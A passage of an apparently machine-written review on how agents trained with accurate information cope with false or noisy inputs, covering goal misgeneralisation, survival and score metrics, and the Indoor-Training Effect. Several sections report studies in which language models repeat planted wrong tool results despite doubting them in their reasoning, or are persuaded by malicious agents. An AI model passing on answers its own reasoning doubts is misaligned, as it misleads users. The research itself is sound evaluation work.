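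When the failure involves a wrong goal, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that could still get through a game's levels in new conditions but did not pursue the intended goal of collecting coins. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires that the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the test. If it couldn't, the problem is a lack of capability instead.

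The theorem establishes only that training may produce the wrong agent, so experiments are needed to measure how often it does. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of training mazes. The threshold was also about 10 per cent in a game with keys and chests, but only 1 per cent in a third game, with cheese on a dish. Training is never quite perfect, so it can produce an agent with the wrong goal if the exceptions are rare enough that the lost reward falls within the margin of error.

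The mouse saw the whole maze accurately, so these percentages don't apply to false signs, where the burden of checking is a further reason to ignore rare exceptions. In the corner game, 1 per cent was enough when the training method selected the mazes where the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible result, because this showed the mouse the informative cases more often.

### Agents that already know better

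A language model may already tend to doubt information before it is trained on the task, because its pretraining text describes forged letters, outdated maps and broken thermometers. This is the most serious objection to the argument that training on accurate information can leave an agent without a habit of checking. It is less certain that the model will apply what it learned from that text when it acts.

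Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search tool and replaced the correct answers in its results with wrong ones that were easy to confuse with them, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The models repeated the planted answer 68 per cent of the time, and 56 per cent of the time on questions they answered correctly without the tool. In some cases a model's written reasoning cast doubt on the result and even included the correct answer, but its reply to the user still gave the false one without a warning. Instructions to verify tool results reduced the problem, so the models had some of the necessary ability but didn't use it by default.

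Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, found a similar gap where the information was accurate but incomplete. Three models that work with images and text solved puzzles such as finding an object under one of four cups. Before each action, the models wrote down which answers they still considered possible. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and a model's own note listed several answers, it still committed to one 3 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the task. Training that rewarded only the final answer lowered average accuracy, which may be because a lucky guess earns as much as an answer based on evidence.

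Training with a reward that compared each action with what the evidence justified then reduced the rate to between 0.1 and 2.2 per cent. Given the same amount of evidence, the trained models were no more accurate than before. They did better because they waited until they had enough, which suggests that they had lacked the habit of looking further, not the ability to interpret what they found.

Models also respond unevenly to being told that a source is unreliable. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model's susceptibility to a wrong suggestion rose from 1.3 to 58.6 per cent when the stated reliability of the source went from 20 to 90 per cent, while GPT-5.4 responded about equally at every level. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt described its source as right 0 per cent of the time. A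 model that believed this description would have moved away from the suggestion. On this evidence, what a model knows about sources weakens the argument that accurate information can fail to teach checking, but does not refute it.

### Memory and skill

An agent with memory might also learn to doubt its sources during the test, even though its policy is frozen. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) trained a neural network with memory on a series of varied tasks and then froze its weights, and the agent could still adapt to a new task. The agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) did the same across a very wide range of simulated tasks, including ones kept out of training. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which language models similarly adjusted their trust in other agents based on past interactions.

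But the agents trained on varied tasks had practised adapting. Clean training gives agents no practice in judging sources, because the sources' reliability never varies. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that adaptive agents often behave erratically on tasks outside their training range. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) found that agents which adapt through memory alone could not cope with such tasks until the researchers resumed updating their weights. The ten-fork path is harder still, because a walker that never inspects discovers a false sign only by taking the wrong branch, which ends the walk. Memory is more useful when the agent can survive its first mistake or see that two sources disagree.

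A further objection is that training on clean information teaches more than trust. An agent also learns how to move, which tools to use and what a plausible answer looks like, all of which it needs when information is bad. Zhang and colleagues' one-legged robot, trained on accurate observations, lost only 8 per cent of its score under random errors. Such results are consistent with the argument, which applies only when success depends on checking.

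*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) concludes that filtering out unreliable tool results helps only if the agent has a good enough answer to fall back on, so the value of doubt can depend on the agent's skill. Checks can also be wrong. For this reason, *When Tools Lie* (2026), which tested mathematical agents with corrupted tools, also measured how often agents flagged a valid result as false. In the ten-fork game, inspection is always correct, so the game makes checking look better than it often is.

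### When checking is the dangerous choice

Inspection on the ten-fork path is also safe. Elsewhere, finding out for oneself can be more dangerous than trusting others. Tórtura and Fontanari (2022) study this in *The synergy between two threats*, using a mathematical population model motivated by Covid-19 disinformation. Each individual must estimate some property of a hazardous environment, and larger errors lower the chance of survival. An individual can explore, which produces an estimate that varies around the true value with variance σ², or copy the estimate of someone chosen at random. With probability γ, the person copied shows a distorted estimate, which multiplies the copier's chance of survival by a random factor between 1 − η and 1. The survivors populate the next generation, which inherits their estimates.

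If everyone explores, a share 1/√(1 + σ²) survives each round, which is 70.7 per cent when σ² = 1. If everyone copies, the share that survives settles at 1 − γ in the long run. Complete trust is therefore better than complete self-reliance as long as

γ < 1 − 1/√(1 + σ²)

When σ² = 1, this means people deceive less than about 29.3 per cent of the time. Copying does well because somebody has already survived using the displayed estimate, whereas exploring means taking a new risk.

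Above that threshold, a little copying may still be best if false information does only mild harm. Trusting no one becomes the best strategy once the harm, η, exceeds

(2/γ) × (1 − √(1 + 2σ²)/(1 + σ²))

With σ² = 1 and deception half of the time, this limit is about 0.54. In more dangerous environments, trusting no one is best under fewer conditions. When σ² exceeds about 6.46, it is never best, even if everybody always deceives.

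These results are for an infinitely large population, and a finite one that only copied would eventually die out. Trust also has an advantage in the model that it lacks on the ten-fork path, because false estimates tend to disappear along with the people who hold them, while a false signpost stays where it is. Still, any comparison of checking with trust should include the risk of checking. If each inspection had a one in ten chance of killing the walker, inspecting would be no safer than following signs that are right nine times in ten, and the walker would still lose 2 points. An evaluator who sees an agent trust a doubtful source should first work out whether checking was the better choice.

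### What an experiment could check

If the argument is right, an agent trained on the ten forks with accurate signs should inspect often early in training, before it has learned to read the signs, and then almost stop. Training with signs that are right 99 per cent of the time should have the same result, since following the signs is still the best policy. At 97 per cent, a well-trained agent should inspect the first three forks. If agents trained at 99 per cent inspect regularly, something other than reward is sustaining the habit.

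Varying the number of points deducted for inspection would provide another test. With no deduction, an agent would earn 100 points on a path with true signs whether it inspected them or just followed them, so training would not reinforce one habit over the other. Separately trained agents should then develop different habits and get very different results in the harsh test, despite equal training scores. Deducting even 1 point for inspection should make the agents more alike, and worse on average in the harsh test.

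An evaluator can also find out what kind of failure has occurred by giving the agent the result of each inspection without making it ask. If the agent then takes the right branch every time, it had the skill and lacked only the habit of checking. The evaluator can also warn the agent before the walk that some signs are false, which is easiest with a language model because it already understands the warning. If the agent then starts to inspect, it had previously seen no reason for doubt. If it understands the warning but still follows the signs, either it isn't acting on what it knows, like the models that answered while their own notes listed several possibilities, or following signs has become its goal.

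## Measuring performance by survival and by score

Each walk on the ten-fork path shows whether the agent survived to the end and how many points it collected. False signs can reduce either survival or score while barely affecting the other, so ranking the same agents by survival can give the opposite order from ranking them by score.

### Survival, step by step

The survival rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the time limit or the end of the task without a terminal failure. It covers the whole episode, so it gives no information about when agents fail. For that an evaluator needs the survival curve, *S*(*t*), which is the share of episodes still free of failure after step *t*. The hazard, *h*(*t*), is the chance of failing at step *t* for an agent that has survived every earlier step. Multiplying the chances of getting through each step gives the curve:

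*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

If each sign is right 90 per cent of the time, a walker that always follows the signs has a hazard of 10 per cent at every fork, and its survival curve falls steadily to 34.9 per cent after ten forks. If a liar turns only the last sign the wrong way, the hazard is zero for nine forks and 100 per cent at the tenth, so an evaluator who stopped after nine forks would record a perfect result.

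*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) plots survival curves for 84,540 runs of language-model agents in a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a reward of 1 and end the episode, or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end. The agents had accurate information, so failures reflected impatience rather than mistaken beliefs about the world. Agents waited to the end in 82.4 per cent of runs. More than a third of the failures came at the first step, where the hazard was 6.2 per cent, compared with an average of about 0.7 per cent over the remaining steps.

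A hazard can fall like this because agents become more reliable the longer they last, or because the weakest agents, or those with the hardest tasks, fail first. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 2 per cent chance of failure at every step and the other half 20 per cent. The pooled hazard falls from 11 per cent at the first step to 4.5 per cent at the tenth, even though no task has become safer, because most of the episodes still running by then are easy ones. Bogdanov and colleagues pooled eight families of models, some of which failed mainly at the start, so their overall curve may partly reflect this effect.

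*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about time horizons, which measure the task length, in human working time, at which an agent fails half the time. Zhao proves that tasks with a constant or even a rising hazard can produce the same curve from which some analysts had concluded that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on. Running each task several times helps to separate these explanations, but only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. That condition failed in four experiments with two open models, where accuracy on the shared first steps fell every time Zhao asked for twice as many steps.

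### Episodes that end without a failure

*Gymnasium* (2024), a standard software interface for reinforcement-learning environments, distinguishes termination, when an episode ends because something final has happened, such as a crash, from truncation, when it ends because time has run out. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that a time limit may be part of the task or may only keep training episodes short. If it is part of the task, the agent should know how much time is left, because the right action can depend on it. The best plan for the ten forks, for instance, is to take the risks at the end.

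A robot that stays upright for all 1,000 steps of a test has succeeded if the task was to last 1,000 steps. If the task was to stay upright indefinitely, the evaluator knows only that the robot lasted at least 1,000 steps, which statisticians call a censored observation.

If every episode has the same step limit, censoring complicates the survival rate only when something other than failure, such as a server crash, ends an episode early. In an invented example, eight episodes have a limit of ten steps. Four agents fail, at steps 2, 4, 6 and 8. The server crashes in two other episodes, after steps 5 and 7, while the agent is still alive. The last two agents reach step 10. The survival rate is 25 per cent if the crashes count as failures, 50 per cent if they count as survivals and 33 per cent if the evaluator discards them.

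The Kaplan-Meier estimate avoids this choice by using each episode for as long as it lasted. At each step where an agent fails, the evaluator divides the number of agents that survived the step by the number running just before it, then multiplies these fractions together.

| Step | Still running | Failures | Share that got through | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
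| 4 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 60% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 40% |

The estimate for all ten steps is 40 per cent. It assumes that the crashes were unrelated to how well the agent was doing. If agents that are doing badly issue so many commands that they crash the server, 40 per cent is too high, and the true figure could be as low as 25 per cent.

An evaluator may also want the mean survival time, the average number of steps an agent lasts. An ordinary average is impossible if some agents had not failed when the test ended. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend a substitute for clinical trials, the average time survived up to a stated horizon *t*\*:

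restricted mean = average of min(*T*, *t*\*)

Here *T* is the time of failure. The result equals the area under the survival curve up to *t*\*. For the eight episodes and a horizon of ten steps, the area is 2 × (1 + 0.875 + 0.75 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 7.25 steps. Averaging the recorded lengths gives 6.5, which is too low because it counts the two crashes as failures.

Royston and Parmar rightly insist on stating the horizon, because it can determine which agent lasts longer on average. Suppose one agent misunderstands its instructions 30 per cent of the time and fails at the first step, but otherwise never fails, while another has a 5 per cent chance of failing at each step. Over ten steps, the second agent lasts longer on average, 8.0 steps against 7.3. Over twenty steps, the first lasts longer, 14.3 against 12.8. Such a reversal can happen whenever two survival curves cross, as *Augmenting the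 logrank test in the design of clinical trials* points out for medical treatments.

### Points, and whose points to count

Score is the points or reward an agent collects in an episode, whether or not it survives. The average score therefore includes what failed agents collected before failing, unless it is calculated only among survivors. An evaluator can also build survival into the score, for instance by giving zero to every agent that fails.

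Here is how four policies for the ten forks compare when each sign is right 90 per cent of the time:

| Policy | Survival | Average points | Average among survivors | Average if failure forfeits all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 34.9% | 58.6 | 100 | 34.9 |
| Always inspect | 100% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Inspect eight, then follow two | 81% | 81.1 | 84 | 68.0 |
| Stop at once | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

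Every policy ranks first, or ties for first, in at least one column. The score among survivors is the most misleading of the four because it ranks the walker with the lowest survival rate first. That walker reaches the end only when all ten signs are true. Following the signs is the best policy on those paths, but the walker cannot detect when it is on one.

Measuring survival alone can hide poor performance, since an agent can get a perfect survival rate by doing nothing. A language-model agent can also finish a task but get it wrong. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), faulty data and statistical evidence lowered the accuracy of eight models by 34 to 53 percentage points, but lowered their progress through the task, measured in completed steps, by only 1 to 4 points.

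The highest average score may be a poor target for anyone who cares about survival. The third policy in the table, which inspects nine forks and follows the last sign, maximises the average at 81.0 points, but the walker survives only 90 per cent of the time. Maximising the average therefore gains a tenth of a point but leads to nine more deaths in every hundred walks.

One remedy is to deduct a fixed penalty from the score for each death. Among the four policies in the table, inspecting everywhere scores best once the penalty exceeds about 5.8 points. The size of the penalty has to come from a judgement, made outside the game, about how serious a failure is.

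### A game in which hesitation kills

Inspecting a fork costs points but never endangers the walker. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, designed a game in which endless checking can be fatal. Four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each has an arithmetic puzzle that gives one part. For the other parts, it sees only which teammates have endorsed an answer, and not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can:

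- pass;
- pay one coin to see another puzzle and solve it independently;
- volunteer a password.

A correct password frees every agent still alive, and a wrong one kills the agent who volunteered to give it. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins. Chen scores an agent by the number of coins it has left if it escapes and gives it zero if it dies.

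Three of the four agents ran on the same language model, and the fourth, called D, followed a script. In the calm scenario D was always right. In five other scenarios D gave wrong answers in one, two or three games near the beginning of a series of eleven. The other agents weren't told about these errors and had to infer them from conflicting endorsements or from the death of a volunteer. D's errors count as noise because the script didn't depend on what the others did. The agents carried a written summary from one game to the next, so they could learn whom to trust.

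Chen tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table gives the average number of coins that each agent kept per game.

| Model | D always right | D wrong in game 1 | Games 1 and 5 | Games 4–5 | Games 1–2 | Games 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.80 | 3.26 | 2.92 | 2.83 | 2.87 | 2.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.79 | 2.53 | 1.86 | 2.57 | 1.92 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.44 | 2.54 | 2.11 | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.09 |
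| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.39 | 2.98 | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.08 | 2.86 | 2.70 | 2.40 | 2.71 | 2.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 1.17 | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

GPT-5.1 came first in all six scenarios, so within this experiment one model had the best policy for both calm and stressful conditions. Chen concludes, however, that no single trust policy is best, and that doing best in calm conditions can trade off against performing well under stress. The results of two lower-ranked models support this. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a hundredth of a coin behind GPT-5.1 when D was reliable, but came fifth of six in four of the other five scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came fifth when D was reliable, but second when D failed in the first two or three games.

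Gemini 3.1 Pro also stayed in second place when D was right for three games and then failed twice. Of the five stressed scenarios, this one most resembles clean experience followed by bad information. Small gaps in the table mean little, because Chen ran the calm scenario only five times per model and the others ten times each.

Chen measured trust by comparing how often a model checked with and without memory of earlier games. When D was reliable, checks per game fell from 2.80 to 0.42 for GPT-5.1 and from 4.86 to 1.33 for Claude Opus 4.6, but only from 6.16 to 5.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. After an error, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D, while the two Claude models rechecked the whole team. Suspicion lasted longer when errors were close together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 per cent of its checks at D after errors in games 1 and 2, compared with 24 per cent after errors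 in games 1 and 5.

The causes of death help to explain the scores. These figures combine the five scenarios in which D made errors.

| Model | Checks per game | Survival | Deaths because nobody volunteered | Deaths from a wrong password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.87 | 84.4% | 68% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.71 | 83.6% | 75% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.75 | 83.4% | 82% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.91 | 74.5% | 78% | 22% |
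| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.31 | 74.0% | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.61 | 43.8% | 99% | 1% |

Multiplying each model's death rate by these shares gives the risk from each cause. Wrong passwords killed about 5 per cent of the GPT-5.1 agents and fewer than 1 per cent of the Gemini 2.5 Flash agents. Rounds without a volunteer killed about 11 per cent and 56 per cent respectively. Heavier checking thus accompanied fewer deaths from bad information but many more from delay. Chen compared different models and did not vary how much each model checked, so something else about Gemini 2.5 Flash may explain its reluctance to volunteer. The result also depends on the rule that punishes delay, and the ten-fork path has no such rule. When a test has several ways to fail, an evaluator should report the causes of failure along with the survival rate.

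### How weights decide a ranking

Designers who don't want a failed agent to lose everything can choose weights for success and failure instead. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, simulated 150 language-model agents finding their way through a simplified New York while 100 others tried to talk them into routes past billboards. Between rounds, the researchers trained both groups further. They gave each navigating agent a utility of

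*U* = *α* × reached − *β* × billboard − *γ* × min(*T*/50, 1)

where "reached" is 1 if the agent got to its destination, "billboard" is 1 if it visited a billboard on the way, and both are otherwise 0. *T* is the number of steps. The default weights are *α* = 1, *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0.05, so a visit to a billboard cancels out an arrival.

In run 10, 57.3 per cent of agents arrived and 76.0 per cent visited a billboard, for an average utility of −0.195. In run 8, 44.7 per cent arrived and 70.7 per cent visited a billboard, for an average utility of −0.269. Run 10 scores higher with the default weights, but run 8 scores higher if *β* is above about 2.4. Run 8 also had more agents that arrived without visiting a billboard, 24 per cent against 18. The right value of *β* depends on what a billboard represents. If it is an irritating advertisement, the default may be too high, but if it is a fraudulent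 payment, 2.4 could be far too low. The two runs also faced differently trained opponents, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to the navigating agents' skill alone.

With the default weights, an agent that never moved would score at least −0.05, unless it started at a billboard, and would beat every version that Sinha and colleagues tested. The ten-fork walker that stops at once is a similar case. Calculating what a do-nothing agent would score is a useful check before trusting any combined measure.

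Success at single decisions can also be misleading. In every run, the agents rejected more than 90 per cent of suggestions to go to a billboard, yet at least 70 per cent of the agents visited one. Some may have passed a billboard without being persuaded to. But a small chance of being persuaded each time can also add up over repeated attempts, and Sinha and colleagues found that 84.6 per cent of the agents that initially rejected a malicious suggestion later gave in.

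### Measuring the change

To measure how well performance carries over from clean to bad information, an evaluator has to compare an agent's score in the clean test, *C*, with its score in the harsh test, *H*. The absolute drop is *C* − *H*, retention is *H*/*C*, and the relative drop is 1 minus retention. The walker that always follows the signs scores 100 points in the clean test and 58.6 in the harsh test, so its absolute drop is 41.4 points and its retention is 58.6 per cent.

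Absolute and relative drops in performance can rank two agents differently. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of work across several software applications. The models attempted the tasks both unaltered and with missing, redundant or incorrect information.

| Model | Clean score | Disturbed score | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
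|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 28.1% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 16.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 48.1% |

Kimi-K3 lost more points, but Hunyuan-3-High lost a larger share of its clean score. Xu and colleagues prefer the relative drop because a model with a low clean score has fewer points to lose and could otherwise appear robust. However, dividing by a low clean score also magnifies the effect of chance. There were only 25 clean tasks, so Hunyuan-3-High's clean score of 16 represents four successes. Its relative drop would have been 31 per cent with three successes and 58 per cent with five.

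Retention can also make an agent that scores poorly in all conditions look robust. In Chen's game, when D failed in the first two games, Gemini 2.5 Flash retained 80 per cent of its calm score and GPT-5.1 retained 76 per cent, although GPT-5.1 kept four times as many coins. With one early failure, Gemini 2.5 Flash retained 136 per cent. Evaluators should therefore always report retention with the two scores used to calculate it. *CHAOS* (2025), which tests models that read charts, tries to avoid this problem with a robustness score that combines the ratio of the two accuracies with the error rate on disturbed charts.

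A further difficulty is that retention depends on where the scale starts. If the ten-fork game gave every walker 100 free points, the follower would score 200 on a clean path and 158.6 on a noisy one. Its retention would rise from 58.6 to 79.3 per cent without any change in its behaviour. Comparing the agent with an untrained one solves this:

retention above the untrained agent = (*H* − *U*ₕ) / (*C* − *U*꜀)

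Here *U*ₕ and *U*꜀ are the untrained agent's scores in the harsh and clean tests. Subtracting them removes the points an agent would earn without training. A walker that picks branches at random averages about 10 points in both tests, so the follower keeps 48.6 of the 90 points it gained from training, or 54 per cent. The measure matters most when an agent can do moderately well by luck. If an untrained agent scores 45 points, an agent that falls from 60 to 50 has lost two thirds of its advantage, although its score has dropped by only a sixth.

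All of these measures compare the clean test with a single harsh one. Testing at several levels of difficulty produces a severity curve, and the area under it divided by the width of the range is the average score. This average depends on the range chosen. Always following the signs averages about 92 points over error rates from 0 to 3 per cent, but only about 51 over rates from 0 to 30 per cent, while always inspecting averages 80 in both cases. A range that matches the conditions of use is more informative than a wide one chosen for convenience.

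A single summary figure can also hide the shape of the curve. *WorkflowPerturb* (2026) tested automatic measures of the quality of agents' plans and found that scores from a language-model judge fell sharply at the first increase in damage, then barely changed. The judge could therefore hardly distinguish plans with 30 per cent damage from those with 50, which the average slope did not show. Plotting the whole curve takes little extra effort once the tests are done.

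### When equal averages hide a decline

Conditions can also worsen during a test, and an average score can hide how much an agent declines as they do. Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical agents that all have an average return of 10 while the distribution shift grows from episode to episode. The first never declines, the second declines slowly, and the third starts highest and ends lowest. As an invented example, the first agent might have returns of 10, 10, 10, 10, the second 12, 11, 9, 8, and the third 16, 12, 8, 4. The third would be a poor choice if conditions were expected to keep worsening.

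They propose treating performance as a time series. An evaluator who controls the shift runs two copies of the trained agent and introduces the shift halfway through the test for only one of them. In a deterministic simulation with fixed random seeds, the copies behave identically up to that point, so the shift causes any later difference. Adding up the differences gives the shift's cumulative impact. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) similarly measures the area between two reward curves for agents that manage congestion on a power grid, and also counts how many episodes the decline and the recovery take.

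If the evaluator can't control the shift, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend fitting a trend to the agent's past returns and forecasting its returns over the next 100 episodes, with a range that should contain 99 per cent of future values. They count one agent as significantly better only if its forecast is higher and the ranges don't overlap.

The two methods gave different impressions of PPO and A2C on Atari games with deliberately altered images. Under constant attack, PPO agents generally did as badly as A2C agents or worse. When the attacks came at random, the forecasts were generally higher for PPO, but the difference was significant only in Pong. PPO agents scored more when the images were accurate, and they seem to have made up ground between attacks. How often bad information arrives can affect which agent looks better, even when the type of attack stays the same.

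In a second experiment, five PPO agents cooperated on a simulated power grid. Replacing one or two of them with agents trained in another group made little difference, but replacing three sharply reduced performance. Replacing just one with an untrained agent reduced performance even more.

These curves run from one episode to the next, while a survival curve follows the steps within an episode. A frozen agent should not get worse across episodes unless its conditions do, so a downward forecast extrapolates the conditions as much as the agent's performance. That may be reasonable for a sensor that is slowly wearing out, but a liar can change tactics between episodes.

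## Reinforcement-learning agents trained without noise

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where agents trained without noise did better in a noisy game than agents trained with the noise, even though training in the test conditions is the normal approach. The name comes from tennis, where a beginner may learn the strokes faster indoors and then play better in the wind than someone who learned outside. The noise in these games was very different from a false sign, which limits how far this result counts against the argument that clean training leaves an agent unprepared.

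### How the indoor experiments worked

Bono and colleagues wrote small grid versions of three Atari games, PacMan, Pong and Breakout. The games were small enough for a program to list every state and calculate the probability of every transition. To make a noisy version, the researchers added a random number, *δ*, to each transition and rescaled the results so that they summed to 1:

*p*′ = (|*S*| × *p* + *δ*) / (|*S*| + Σ*δ*)

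Here *p* is the original probability of moving to a particular next state, |*S*| is the number of states, and the sum covers all possible next states. The researchers drew new values of *δ* before every game from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 (low noise) or 0.5 (high noise).

The noise allows moves that the rules forbid, such as a ghost jumping across the grid in one step. A negative *δ* on a forbidden move would give that move a negative probability, and the formula doesn't specify how to handle this. If the program treats such values as zero, a forbidden jump happens on about 4 per cent of steps with low noise and 17 per cent with high noise. The agent still accurately sees where everything is, including a ghost that has just jumped.

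The 60 variants appear to break down like this:

| Game | Layouts | Opponent | Noise levels | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PacMan | 3 | random ghost, or a ghost that follows PacMan (two strengths) | none, low, high | 27 |
| PacMan | 3 | ghost that sometimes teleports (two rates) | none | 6 |
| Pong | 2 | random paddle, or a paddle that follows the ball (two strengths) | none, low, high | 18 |
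| Breakout | 3 | none | none, low, high | 9 |

On this count, 36 of the 60 contain added noise.

The agents used Q-learning or SARSA, two standard algorithms that keep their value estimates in a table. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, with ten test episodes after every ten training episodes, and the researchers averaged the results of 500 agents. For each noisy game, they compared agents trained in the original game with agents trained in the noisy one, testing both groups in the noisy game.

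### Where clean training won and lost

On the hardest PacMan layout, clean training outperformed matched training with both algorithms, both noise levels and both exploration methods. The gap remained after 1,000 episodes. Clean-trained agents also did better on layouts of Pong and Breakout. The effect also appeared when the researchers changed the opponent instead of adding noise. Agents trained against a random ghost did better against a teleporting ghost than agents trained against the teleporting one. Changing the Pong paddle's behaviour had a similar but smaller effect, although the article's text and caption differ on which paddle the agents trained against.

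Q-learning agents trained without noise did worse than those trained with it on the easiest PacMan layout with a random ghost. Bono and colleagues report "several cases" in which training without noise worked better, but do not say how many there were among the 60 variants. The differences they highlight are statistically significant, but even a small difference would be significant with 500 agents in each group.

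### Why practice without noise can help

A suitable learner with enough noisy practice would find the best policy for the noisy game, so agents trained without noise can only outperform the matched agents if the matched agents have not yet learned that policy. They may not have learned it even though the learning curves had levelled off by 1,000 episodes. The agents updated their tables by a fixed proportion each time, so recent random outcomes kept disturbing the estimates.

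Clean training can work better than noisy training when practice is limited. In an invented example, one corridor is worth 10 points and another 8. An agent trained without noise learns which is better by trying each once. If noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points to every attempt, an agent that tries each corridor ten times and compares the averages will choose the worse one about 33 per cent of the time. With a hundred tries of each, it still does so 8 per cent of the time, and with a thousand, almost never. The noise affects both corridors equally, so the clean-trained agent's choice is also right in the noisy test.

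PacMan's noise probably works in much the same way. Suppose a forbidden jump happens with probability *ε* and is equally likely to lead to any state. The value of action *a* in state *s* is then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*) + *γ* × [(1 − *ε*) × *V*ₙ(*s*, *a*) + *ε* × *V*ₐ]

where *R*(*s*) is the reward in that state, *γ* is the discount on later rewards, *V*ₙ is the average value of the next state under the normal rules, and *V*ₐ is the average value of all states. The last term is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action is best. The noise therefore only reduces the weight on the future from *γ* to *γ*(1 − *ε*). Bono and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, which falls to about 0.865 with low noise and 0.75 with high noise. A slightly less far-sighted version of the clean policy is then the best policy for the noisy game, and an agent can learn most of it from clean practice.

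Similar evidence exists for neural networks and for noise in observations. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) cites a 2022 benchmark by Glossop and colleagues, who trained agents to balance a pole on a cart. Agents trained with noisy observations did worse at every level of test noise than agents trained without noise.

Bordne and Biedenkapp looked for the cause in three simulated walking and running tasks. Random errors with an average of zero should cancel out over many samples if the network gives early and late samples equal weight. But networks tend to fit their early experience too closely and then become less able to change. Resetting the network every 200,000 steps improved performance on the two harder tasks, and its advantage over the standard method generally grew with the observation noise. This is consistent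 with noise damaging learning as well as making the task harder to perform. In the most difficult settings, however, the main problem was that the agents' value estimates grew out of control.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) gives another reason not to assume that matching noise levels is best. It tested how well a policy with limited observations could predict the actions of an expert that saw the full state. The simulated bodies had motor noise of 0.2, but the expert trained at that level was not the easiest to predict. Policies with smaller prediction errors tended to perform better.

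### Overlap between the states explored

Bono and colleagues explain the wins and losses by what the agents explored during training. For each pair of agents, they calculated the percentage of state-action pairs that only one of the two had tried. This percentage was higher on average in the games where matched training won. On the middle PacMan layout, where clean training won, the two agents had tried almost all the same state-action pairs. On the easiest layout, where clean training lost, a large share had been tried by only one agent.

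This makes sense for agents that use tables, because a table has no learned value for an action the agent never tried. In MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, Bono gives the example of a tennis player who practises only the forehand indoors and then needs a backhand outside.

One of the published statistics contradicts this explanation. The article reports a correlation of +0.43 for PacMan and +0.26 for Pong between the difference in exploration and the "reward gap", which it defines as the clean-trained agent's reward minus the matched agent's. By this definition, clean-trained agents did relatively better the more their exploration differed from that of the matched agents. *Look Around!*, the earlier preprint by Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), gives the same two correlations but defines the gap as matched minus clean. That definition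 fits both the explanation and the comparison of averages, so the published definition is probably a mistake.

Even with the sign corrected, the correlations are modest, and the researchers observed exploration but did not control it. A better test would start some clean-trained agents from random positions so that they visit states they would otherwise miss. If the explanation is right, these agents should catch up with the matched agents on the easiest PacMan layout.

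### Limits of the Indoor-Training Effect

The researchers compared agents by mean reward, which combines points and deaths. PacMan gained 20 for eating a pellet and 500 for finishing a game, and lost 200 for being killed and 1 for every step. If an agent finished five more games in every hundred instead of dying, its average would rise by 35, as much as if it ate 1.75 more pellets per game. An appendix to the preprint lists different rewards, 10 for a pellet and −500 for a death, which would make the same improvement equal to five more pellets per game. Without survival rates, it is unclear whether the clean-trained agents died less often or just collected more points.

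The effect may also be weaker for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks instead of tables. The supplement reports consistent results for 50 deep Q-network agents, each trained for 10,000 episodes in PacMan, but the published discussion lists deep reinforcement learning as an open question. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) found that training language-model agents with noise improved their performance in both noisy and clean tests.

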